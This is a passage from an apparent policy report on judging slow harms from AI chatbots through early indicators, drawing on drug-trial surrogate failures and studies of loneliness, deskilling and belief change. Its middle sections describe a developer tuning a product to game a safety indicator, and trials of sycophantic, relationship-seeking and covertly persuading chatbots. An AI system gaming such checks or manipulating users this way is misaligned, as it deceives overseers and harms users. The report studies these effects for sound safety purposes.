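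Systolic blood pressure did move the wrong way, rising by 5.4 mmHg, so torcetrapib would have failed the FDA's later 3 mmHg limit. But the rise seems too small to explain the harm. Based on the relationship in Canoy and colleagues' review, a 5.4 mmHg rise means about 12 percent more cardiovascular events. The fall in LDL should have worked against that. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021) reports about 22 percent fewer events for each millimole per litre that LDL falls. The ILLUMINATE doctors had aimed to get patients' LDL below 100 milligrams per decilitre before the trial, so a further 25 percent drop would be at most about 0.65 millimoles per litre, or 15 percent fewer events. Together, the two indicators predict roughly no change in events, but events rose by 25 percent.

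Differences among patients did not support the blood pressure explanation either. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. That comparison is weak evidence because patients were not randomly assigned to larger or smaller rises in pressure. The investigators also suspected aldosterone, a salt-regulating hormone that torcetrapib increased, but could not determine the cause.

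Later drugs of the same class cast doubt on whether raising HDL protects the heart. In *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues found that evacetrapib also improved cholesterol readings, but the hazard ratio for cardiovascular events was 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11). Only one of four outcome trials in the class showed a clear benefit, which Nurmohamed and colleagues attribute to lower LDL in a review with ties to a company developing such a drug. They also note that genetic variants that raise only HDL are not associated with heart disease. So although HDL predicts heart disease well, it probably does little to prevent it.

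A better indicator might have caught torcetrapib's harm. Williams and colleagues used stored blood from 494 ILLUMINATE participants to calculate a nine-protein risk score that researchers had developed earlier in other patients. Within three months, predicted risk had risen by 1.08 percentage points on torcetrapib relative to the comparison group. This is encouraging, because the score covers more of the body's processes than cholesterol does. But the study examined only one drug, was done after the harm was known, and used a sample chosen so that about half the participants had gone on to have an event. Several of the researchers also worked for the company that measured the proteins.

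### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test of whether an indicator can replace the harm. Once you know someone's indicator reading, also knowing whether they used the product should tell you nothing more about their risk:

P(harm | indicator, product) = P(harm | indicator)

Here P means probability, and the bar means "given". For the criterion to hold in CAST, a patient on flecainide and a patient on placebo with the same number of extra beats would need the same risk of death. Patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats than those on placebo but died more than twice as often, so the criterion fails badly.

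An early indicator can mislead when the product also affects the harm by a route the indicator doesn't measure. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure enough to cut heart attacks by 10 percent but also damages the heart directly, raising them by 25 percent. Heart attacks then rise by about 13 percent overall (0.90 × 1.25 ≈ 1.13), although someone who measured only blood pressure would expect them to fall by 10 percent.

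An early indicator can also mislead when something unmeasured affects both the indicator and the harm. People with more free time may use an app more this week and also be more likely to use it next year. A change that increases this week's use does not give anyone more free time, so it may not increase next year's use.

To check the criterion, researchers need data on the product, the indicator and the eventual harm for the same people, so they need the outcome trial that the indicator was meant to replace. Past trials of similar products can make the criterion plausible for a new product, but they can't establish it.

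### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a product improves an indicator, improving that indicator is good for health on average, and the product still does harm. This can happen even if the product affects the harm only through the indicator. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives an invented example based on heart-rhythm drugs. The version below converts the example's probabilities into numbers of people and shows the same 1,000 people without and with the drug. Of these, 300 are fragile and 700 are robust, but no test can tell them apart.

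| | Steady rhythm, no drug | Steady rhythm, drug | Survivors, no drug | Survivors, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 fragile people | 294 | 237 | 288 | 232 |
| 700 robust people | 14 | 693 | 686 | 693 |
| All 1,000 | 308 | 930 | 974 | 925 |

The drug triples the number of people with a steady rhythm, but deaths rise from 26 to 75. Fragile people always die without a steady rhythm and nearly always survive with one. Robust people have a 99 percent chance of surviving with a steady rhythm and a 98 percent chance without one. The drug steadies the rhythm of 679 more robust people, which saves about 7 lives, but it disturbs the rhythm of 57 fragile people, nearly all of whom would otherwise have survived.

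Ordinary data would show little sign of the problem. Among people who don't take the drug, those with a steady rhythm survive slightly more often (98.0 versus 97.2 percent). A steady rhythm also helps people on average. If all 1,000 had one, survival would be 30 percentage points higher than if none did.

Yin and colleagues derive a condition that rules the paradox out. The indicator's effect on health must be large, not just beneficial. If the product has no other route to the harm, one way to meet the condition is for the effect to exceed the share of people on the drug whose rhythm is still unsteady plus the share of people off the drug who have a steady rhythm and survive. In the example these shares are 7 and 30 percent, so the effect would need to be above 37 percentage points. It is only 30, so a regulator who applied the condition would refuse to rely on the indicator.

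Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, build similar caution into the indicator. Their method evaluates the indicator under the least favourable assumptions that the data allow, and reduces its weight towards zero when the product could affect the indicator and health in opposite directions.

### How an uncertain link widens the bound

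Even a fairly good indicator adds uncertainty that its own confidence interval leaves out. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, distinguish an indicator that predicts which people will suffer the harm from one that predicts which products will cause it. An upper-bound rule needs the second kind. To test for this, researchers can plot each past product's effect on the indicator against its effect on the harm and fit a line. A new product will fall some distance from that line, and the typical distance is the prediction error.

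Take an invented product with an indicator ratio of 1.05 and a standard error of 0.081, about what 611 indicator events would give. The upper bound on the indicator is 1.05 × exp(1.96 × 0.081), or 1.23. Now suppose that in past products the logarithm of the effect on the harm was half the logarithm of the effect on the indicator, with a prediction error of 0.15. The predicted harm ratio is the square root of 1.05, about 1.02, and its standard error is

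√((0.5 × 0.081)² + 0.15²) = 0.155

The upper bound on the harm is therefore 1.02 × exp(1.96 × 0.155), or about 1.38. The product fails a 1.3 limit on the harm even though it passes the same limit on the indicator.

| What the bound describes | Estimate | Standard error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The indicator | 1.05 | 0.081 | 1.23 |
| The harm, if the link were exact | 1.02 | 0.041 | 1.11 |
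| The harm, with a prediction error of 0.15 | 1.02 | 0.155 | 1.39 |
| The harm, with unlimited indicator data | 1.02 | 0.150 | 1.37 |

Collecting more indicator data barely helps. Even unlimited data would only lower the bound to 1.37, because the prediction error, with a standard error of 0.15, would remain. By the event formula, about 178 confirmed cases of the harm itself would give the same precision. That could be enough for an entry limit of 1.8, but to pass the 1.3 limit, this product would need a prediction error below about 0.11.

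The true bound is probably higher still, because researchers must estimate the prediction error from past products, and there may be only a few. When there are few trials, Hughes and colleagues replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier, which in this example raises the bound to about 1.46 with ten past trials and 1.58 with five.

The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. CAST's risk ratio of 2.5 has a natural logarithm of about 0.92, roughly six times the prediction error used here. A line fitted to drugs whose early indicators predicted their outcomes well would have made that result seem practically impossible.

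### Combining many indicators

One response is to measure several indicators, in the hope that together they capture every route to the outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for combining them. Researchers first fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the indicators, using older data on people for whom both are known. They then run a short experiment on the new product, use the model to predict each participant's long-term outcome, and compare the average predictions for the treatment and control groups. In the simplest version, this means multiplying the product's effect on each indicator by that indicator's weight in the model and adding up the results.

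The method rests on three assumptions:

- The two groups in the experiment are comparable, which random assignment ensures.
- The indicators together meet Prentice's criterion.
- People with the same indicator readings have the same long-term prospects in the older data and in the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions cannot be tested without long-term outcomes from the experiment. The prediction could therefore be badly wrong even if nothing in the data looks unusual.

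One test of the method used data from a Californian job-training programme. It treated the long-term results for one site, Riverside, as unknown and used data from three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predicted later employment. Six quarters of Riverside data were then enough to come close to the programme's real effect over nine years, with a standard error 35 percent smaller than that of the direct nine-year estimate. This is a good result, but the conditions were favourable because the sites belonged to the same programme and the indicators included early employment itself.

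*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) reports a wider test on nine randomised trials in poorer countries, which followed people for 5 to 20 years after cash grants, deworming, psychotherapy and other programmes. On average, the index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations, and its standard errors were about half those from the real outcomes. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index's estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect.

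A lower bound is a cautious estimate of a benefit, but a cautious estimate of a harm needs an upper bound. Bernard and colleagues attribute the error partly to missing indicators, and an index that misses some of the ways a harm arises will probably understate the harm in the same way. The estimate in a safety test would then be too low and its interval too narrow. Both make it easier for a harmful product to pass.

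### What technology companies have found

Online companies have the most experience with these methods, because they run thousands of short experiments and care about whether customers stay. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 test versions of the company's recommendation algorithms. The researchers used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its 63-day average, then compared the conclusions from the prediction with those from the full 63 days.

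The prediction and the 63-day result agreed about 95 percent of the time on whether a version had a significant positive effect, a significant negative effect or neither. But always guessing "no effect" would have been right about 79 percent of the time, because that share of versions had no significant effect at 63 days. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the prediction, 79 percent were significantly better at 63 days (the precision). These launches would have included 65 percent of all the versions that were significantly better at 63 days (the recall) and none that were significantly worse.

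Netflix can accept missing a third of the good ideas. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53 percent more two-week experiments would make up for the missed ideas, and shorter experiments leave room for the extra ones. A regulator can't make up for missing a harm by testing more products.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought it rare for an effect to change direction between the short and long run, and said it was hard to improve on a simple early measurement of the outcome itself. But effects do sometimes reverse. When Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users, these users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. When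 YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

An effect can also grow over time without changing direction. When Pandora, a music service, varied how many advertisements listeners heard, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as at two months. A harm that is below a safety margin at two months could therefore exceed it after a year.

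It is unclear how much of this carries over to harms. Sigerson and colleagues say that a similar prediction problem may arise when a company adjusts a chatbot's underlying model or standing instructions, but they are writing about business outcomes, mostly future use and revenue. The Netflix test predicted a measure over 63 days from the same measure over the first two weeks, or 22 percent of that period, but a slow harm may have no early version to measure. If heavy use leads to dependence after a year, there may be no cases in the first two weeks. Dependent users also keep coming back, so a company's measure of success could rise along with the harm.

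*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, after one month, an index built from early data matched the effect on 18-month revenue. This shows that predictions over longer periods can work, but revenue is again a business outcome.

Companies also have much less long-term data on harmful changes than on changes that looked good early, because they usually stop an experiment when the early results are clearly bad. Participants in the workshop noted that validating an index on such data assumes it works equally well for harmful and beneficial changes. Short experiments also overrepresent the most active users. And a permanent change keeps affecting people after the experiment ends, in ways the early measurements can't have captured. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

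### When a developer optimises the indicator

An indicator becomes less reliable once a developer starts trying to improve it. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. A clickbait advertisement gets many clicks from people who have no interest in buying, and those clicks don't lead to sales.

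A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a similar problem with notifications. Suppose that people who use an app on day 7 are more likely to be using it on day 60. A team can raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification that day. More people will open the app, but that is weak evidence that more will be using it on day 60.

The invented product with the bound of 1.39 shows how this could defeat a safety rule. Suppose its developer finds a way to cut the indicator ratio by a fifth, from 1.05 to 0.84, without changing users' risk of harm. The formula now predicts a harm ratio of 0.92, with an upper bound of about 1.24, so the product passes the 1.3 limit.

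If a company keeps the changes that improve an indicator, it will keep some that improve only the indicator, even if nobody intends this. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Drug companies face a milder form of the problem. They can select molecules for their effect on cholesterol, but they can't adjust a pill every week after it goes on sale.

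Several indicators are harder to game than one. Athey and colleagues suggest adding time spent on the website to clicks, since clickbait is less likely to raise both. A regulator could also keep some indicators out of the developer's targets and use them only for checking. But a developer that optimises every indicator in an index can still weaken its link to the long-term outcome, so someone has to keep measuring that link with new long-term experiments. Sigerson and colleagues add that these experiments need to test the same kind of change that the index will be used to judge, because an index learned from notifications can be very misleading about a ranking algorithm.

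*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) works out how much weight a company should give an indicator when it can also observe the outcome it cares about, but only with a lot of noise. The best weight on the indicator falls towards zero as the experiment grows. By that logic, a product with hundreds of millions of users has the least reason to rely on an indicator, since even a rare harm would produce enough cases to count. But having more users doesn't make a slow harm appear sooner. In the first months an indicator may be the only evidence available, and it is then more useful for warning of harm than for proving that the product is safe.

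## Which harms from AI systems are slow, and what has been measured so far?

Four harms from AI systems could take months or years to appear: emotional dependence and loneliness, worsening mental health, loss of skill, and gradual change of belief. Most of the randomised trials on these harms lasted two to eight weeks. The studies that ran for a year or more did not randomly assign anyone to use AI. Only loss of skill has an early indicator with a measured link to a later harm, and that evidence comes from a single medical procedure.

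### Emotional dependence and loneliness

Researchers offer two main explanations of how a chatbot could make people lonelier. The first is displacement, in which users take questions and troubles to the chatbot instead of to friends, relatives or colleagues. The second comes from research on addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

The best-known trial is a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot in different ways for four weeks. Some typed, while others spoke with a chatbot that had a neutral or an engaging voice. Some discussed personal matters, some had impersonal tasks, and some chose their own topics. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on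 the chatbot and problematic use of it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questionnaires, which score loneliness from 1 to 4 and both emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5.

In the updated version of the trial report, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. But as Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, the trial did not assign the amount of use, so people who were already struggling may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one is worse than not using one.

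A larger trial did find an effect of the chatbot's manner. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted an open model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet users of the warm versions reported more separation distress (sadness when the week's conversations ended), scoring about 6 points higher on average, and their distress grew faster over the month. The four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

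Separation distress is a promising early indicator because researchers can measure it within a month, and a randomised trial showed that a design choice raises it. But most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and some sadness at that point may be harmless. The trial was also too short to show whether the most distressed users later became dependent or lonely.

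In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment, taking AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks rather than company. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, with an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. That group also met others in person more often, and some described asking friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. Their emotional state, general well-being and working time did not change significantly.

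Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. But by then 34 percent of the one-day group had stopped answering, compared with 24 percent of the two-week group, and uneven dropout can create a difference by itself. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, and those who gave it up for two weeks may have expected to feel better. The result is still some of the best evidence that ordinary use causes social harm, though the harm looks small.

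Two studies followed people for a year. One, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Greater use of social chatbots predicted greater loneliness later, but only on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline, though feeling disconnected did predict more chatbot use. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn describes it as intuitive that lonely people turn to chatbots, but surprising that chatbot use predicts later loneliness.

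The other year-long study concerns Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later, but it had an indirect link through continued use. Early heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the second survey saw less of others and had lower well-being. This indirect link was tiny, about 0.03 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of early use. The second survey measured use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so people may have kept using the chatbot because they were unhappy. In addition, 63 percent of the original group did not answer the second survey.

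Companion chatbots also help lonely people, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness after single conversations and over a week. Talking to the companion helped more than keeping a journal or watching YouTube, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer worked better than texting with a companion, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

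Both sets of findings could be right. A user could feel less lonely after every conversation and still be lonelier after a year, if the conversations gradually replace time with friends. Loneliness measured right after a chat would then be misleading, because it would improve while the slow harm got worse.

Minutes of use are easier for a company to record, but they don't consistently predict how users fare. Heavier users did worse in Fang and colleagues' trial. In the Character.AI study, heavier use predicted more reliance on the chatbot for companionship a year later, but hardly predicted well-being. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the time people spent with AI each day was unrelated to how much their loneliness fell when they stopped. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping. This is weak evidence that the harm builds up slowly, since people who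 signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

### Worsening mental health, including delusions and self-harm

A chatbot that readily agrees with its user could strengthen a delusion or a plan for self-harm, because each conversation can start from beliefs that the last one confirmed. Lawsuits over the deaths of young users have drawn attention to this concern. But it is rarely possible to tell from a single case whether the product caused the harm, as with a heart attack in a diabetes patient.

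The most widely quoted numbers come from OpenAI's scan of its own traffic. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07 percent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations that contain explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer calculated that these shares meant about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, respectively.

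These figures show that many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT made them ill. Any population that large includes people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts. A weekly snapshot also cannot show whether anyone got worse or how long the people flagged had been using the chatbot.

Rare conditions are hard to count accurately, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its estimates considerably. A hypothetical example shows how counting errors could let a harmful chatbot pass an upper-bound rule. Suppose that 700 in every million users develop signs of psychosis, and that a new version raises this to 1,050, a risk ratio of 1.5. If the detection software wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand, it adds about 1,000 false cases per million users of each version, and the measured ratio drops to 2,050 divided by 1,700, or about 1.21. With a million users of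 each version, the upper bound would be about 1.29, so the new version would pass a limit of 1.3.

Independent reviewers could remove some of the false cases, as they do in drug trials, but specialists do not always agree. When psychiatrists and psychologists judged ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, any two of them reached the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time.

OpenAI also reports that an update cut replies that fell short of its guidelines by an estimated 65 to 80 percent. The update came with new tests of emotional reliance and mental health, which OpenAI describes as checks that the model does not produce disallowed content. These measurements cover the model's replies, not whether fewer users became ill, though better replies may well protect people.

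Evidence about users themselves is limited and mixed. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises a quasi-experiment, a study that compares existing groups without assigning people to them at random, in which several kinds of distressed expression increased among users of AI companions. Users also described emotional validation and chances to practise social situations.

On the favourable side, the review of companion research reports that 3 percent of users of Replika, a companion app, said it had helped keep them from suicide. In a six-week study it describes, college students given a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not get one. The suicide figure is weak evidence, because people cannot know for certain what they would have done without the app. It should still count in any decision to restrict such products, because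 some of those users may have had no other help.

Flagged conversations are the obvious early indicator for this group of harms. To validate them, researchers would have to follow flagged and unflagged users and compare later diagnoses, hospital admissions and deaths. They would also have to show that a version of the chatbot that produces more flags causes more illness. This may not hold, because a version that makes people comfortable disclosing suicidal thoughts might produce more flags but fewer deaths.

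### Loss of skill

People who hand a task to an AI get less practice at it, and may stop paying close attention even when they do it themselves. The clearest measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas. These are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals already track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

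In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study of experienced doctors who had begun using such software in some of their examinations. The doctors' detection rate in examinations without the software fell from 28.4 percent before they began using it to 22.4 percent afterward. HMP Global Learning Network reports a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point drop, which implies roughly 700 examinations in each period.

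A before-and-after difference could have other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, therefore treats the result as a signal that needs testing rather than an established effect. The same review describes a randomised trial in which AI raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent while doctors were using it. If both results are right, patients benefit while doctors use the software but are worse off when those doctors work without it.

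A later and larger study found no overall loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure closely related to the adenoma rate, was 29.7 percent before the doctors used AI and 30.0 percent after they stopped. The rate fell for six doctors, rose for five and stayed the same for two.

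This null result is less reassuring under an upper-bound rule. The harm here is a fall in detection, so the lower bound matters. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The bottom of that interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. The study therefore could not exclude a loss of around 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported.

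The two studies also differed in when they measured unassisted work. Budzyń and colleagues measured it while the doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. They cite an earlier study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was helping, a habit that people might drop again. They also cite a three-year observational study in which unassisted detection held steady after a hospital introduced AI, but doctors also gain experience over three years, which could mask a loss.

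For this harm, unlike the others, researchers have measured how the indicator relates to the eventual outcome, cancer. *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* reports that each additional percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with 3 percent fewer cancers after the examination and 5 percent fewer deaths from those cancers. *Higher Adenoma Detection Rates at Screening Associated With Lower Long-Term Colorectal Cancer* (Cross, Robbins and colleagues, 2022) found a link in the same direction in a British screening trial with a median follow-up of 17 years. *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* covers 172,536 people who had a colonoscopy after a positive stool test. Hospitals with high detection rates examined 29 percent of these people but had only 12 percent of the later cancers.

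These numbers allow a rough conversion like the FDA's for blood pressure. If the 3 percent rule also holds in reverse, a lasting fall of 6 points means a risk ratio of about 1.20 for later cancer (1 divided by 0.97 six times). The interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points becomes a range of about 1.05 to 1.38. On these figures, AI use would set off an alarm for patients whose doctors worked without it. It would also fail a limit of 1.3, because the top of the range is above that.

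That conversion relies on a weaker link than the one for blood pressure. Doctors who find many adenomas may be better in other ways too, so the difference between good and mediocre doctors may not equal the effect of one doctor getting worse. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* adds that researchers do not yet know whether finding the extra small polyps that AI detects reduces cancer deaths. If many of those polyps are harmless, missing them may matter less than the 3 percent rule implies. The conversion also leaves out the uncertainty in the rule, and including it would widen the range further.

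### Gradual change of belief

A chatbot could change what people believe by steering them towards a view in steps too small to notice, or by agreeing with them so consistently that they stop considering alternatives.

The most direct test of slow steering found a very small effect. In November 2026 Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people, in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Opinion moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

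This result is reassuring about one kind of slow harm, but the experiment concerned a policy question that may seldom arise in ordinary use, and eight weeks is short compared with years of daily conversation. Even so, the result counts against the idea that small nudges must add up to a large change. It also means that the usual short test of persuasion, a single open argument, is a poor early indicator of the effects of covert influence.

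In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested how constant agreement from an AI affects people. For three weeks, 1,364 people in the United States either used no AI or discussed personal problems every other day with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. Compared with the neutral AI, the agreeable one had no significant effect on intellectual humility, and it did not make people more certain of their opinions or more likely to rate themselves above the average person.

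People who used the agreeable AI were less satisfied with their real-life social contact, rating it 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 among those who used the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before, but became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, agreeable chatbots may be more of a risk to relationships than to beliefs.

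Beliefs about AI itself may be easier to shift. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of conversations changed participants' views on whether AI systems are conscious, and that users of the warmer versions came to see the AI as more like a friend than a tool.

None of this work has produced a good early indicator. Confidence measured after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Participants felt increasingly understood by the AI, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not follow them long enough to learn whether that feeling predicts lasting changes of mind.

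### Can tests of single answers reveal slow harm?

Most safety tests examine what a model produces. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical behaviour in AI from 257 research papers. It found that 57 percent assessed the model, 43 percent its output, and 25 percent the interaction between output and user (some measures fell into more than one group). Few came with guidance on what score should lead to a change in the product. The review stopped collecting papers in early 2024, so newer work may be more balanced.

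Li and colleagues argue that such tests miss harm that accumulates. They imagine a user who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read it alone would approve it. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps confirming the same story.

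Social media is the precedent for slow harms from AI systems. Moderators can check every post in a feed and find nothing wrong, even though the feed as a whole shows a person only a narrow range of views. Researchers found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online later expressed more of it. Among adolescents, social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others, and little change for the rest, and averages hid these large differences. Li and colleagues treat these findings as a guide to what researchers should measure, not as proof that chatbots have the same effects.

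The chatbot trials give the argument some direct support. Someone who tested Kirk and colleagues' models for one session would have strongly preferred the warm ones, and would have missed both their fading appeal and the growing distress at separation. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, and 55 percent wanted to continue with the agreeable one. A developer who trains on first impressions would therefore tend to select the behaviour that lowered participants' satisfaction with other people in the three-week trial.

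Good answers cannot rule out slow harm, but this does not mean that any particular harm builds up. That has to be measured, and in the covert persuasion experiment the harm barely built up. Longer simulated conversations can help developers find worrying patterns, such as an assistant growing steadily more certain about an unproven story. But they cannot establish whether harm builds up in real users, because a simulated user does not become lonely or ill.

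Critics usually object that long studies are expensive and keep useful products from people who need them. A two-year wait is a real loss for a lonely person who could get relief from a chatbot tonight. Li and colleagues reply that the evidence should match the product's purpose. A tool for a single isolated task needs little evidence, while a permanent personal adviser needs evidence about sustained use, and developers can try reversible safeguards in the meantime. Long studies also don't have to come before launch. The FDA let companies sell diabetes drugs while they were still collecting most of the data, though the history of naltrexone-bupropion shows how easily post-launch studies can lapse.

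A harder problem is that AI products change faster than long studies finish. The Character.AI study ran from September 2024 to May 2026, and its findings may not apply to the models that replaced the ones participants first used. One partial solution is to study features that persist across versions. Kirk and colleagues varied warmth while keeping the same underlying model, and a result about warmth can still apply after that model is replaced. They also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be more relationship-seeking, so the feature is becoming more common.

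| Harm | Candidate indicator | Longest follow-up | Link between indicator and later harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence and loneliness | Separation distress; minutes of use | 12 months in surveys; about 5 weeks in a randomised trial | Weak. Separation distress is untested against later harm, and minutes of use have a mixed record |
| Worsening mental health | Conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent | 12 months for general well-being, in a survey; weekly snapshots for severe symptoms | Not established. The published figures include no later diagnoses, hospital admissions or deaths |
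| Loss of skill (colonoscopy) | Detection rate without AI | 3 years for doctors' skill; median of 17 years for patients' cancers | Moderate. Low detection goes with more cancer, but nobody has shown this for a fall caused by AI |
| Gradual change of belief | Change in opinion or certainty after a conversation | 8 weeks in a randomised trial | Poor. Open persuasion in one conversation was far stronger than eight weeks of covert persuasion |

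## Who would AI users be compared with?

People also become lonely, fall ill and lose skills without AI, so a count of harms among AI users means little until researchers know how often the same harms occur among similar people who don't use the product. In a drug trial, the placebo group provides that rate, and its members usually can't get the new drug elsewhere. But people denied one chatbot in a trial can easily use another.

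### Why non-users are hard to find

The simplest trial would recruit people who have never used AI and give it to half of them. Zhao and colleagues point out that this becomes harder as the number of such people shrinks. Those who remain are also likely to be unusual, so a result from them might not apply to everyone else.

Comparing heavy users with light users is easier, but the two groups differ before they start using a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot is harmless, one person in ten is already distressed, and distressed people are four times as likely as others to have a mental health crisis in the next year. Suppose they are also twice as likely to be heavy users (40 percent against 20) because they want someone to talk to. Heavy users will then have crises at 1.26 times the rate of light users, only because more of them were distressed at the start. With 611 events, the interval would run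 from about 1.05 to 1.50, so the harmless chatbot would fail a 1.3 limit and set off an alarm. If distressed people tended to avoid chatbots instead, the same comparison could make a harmful chatbot look safe.

Researchers can adjust for distress measured at the start of a study, but distress changes from week to week, and someone may turn to a chatbot because of a bad week. People who quit are no better as a comparison group. Of the 439 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues followed up with after a year, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Some may have quit because they had made friends, and others because the chatbot upset them.

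Social media research shows how unreliable such comparisons can be. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a large randomised experiment, then tried to reproduce its result without using the random assignment. They compared heavier and lighter users with similar characteristics, and also followed the same people over time. Both methods erred in unpredictable directions, sometimes suggesting a benefit where the experiment had found a harm, or the reverse.

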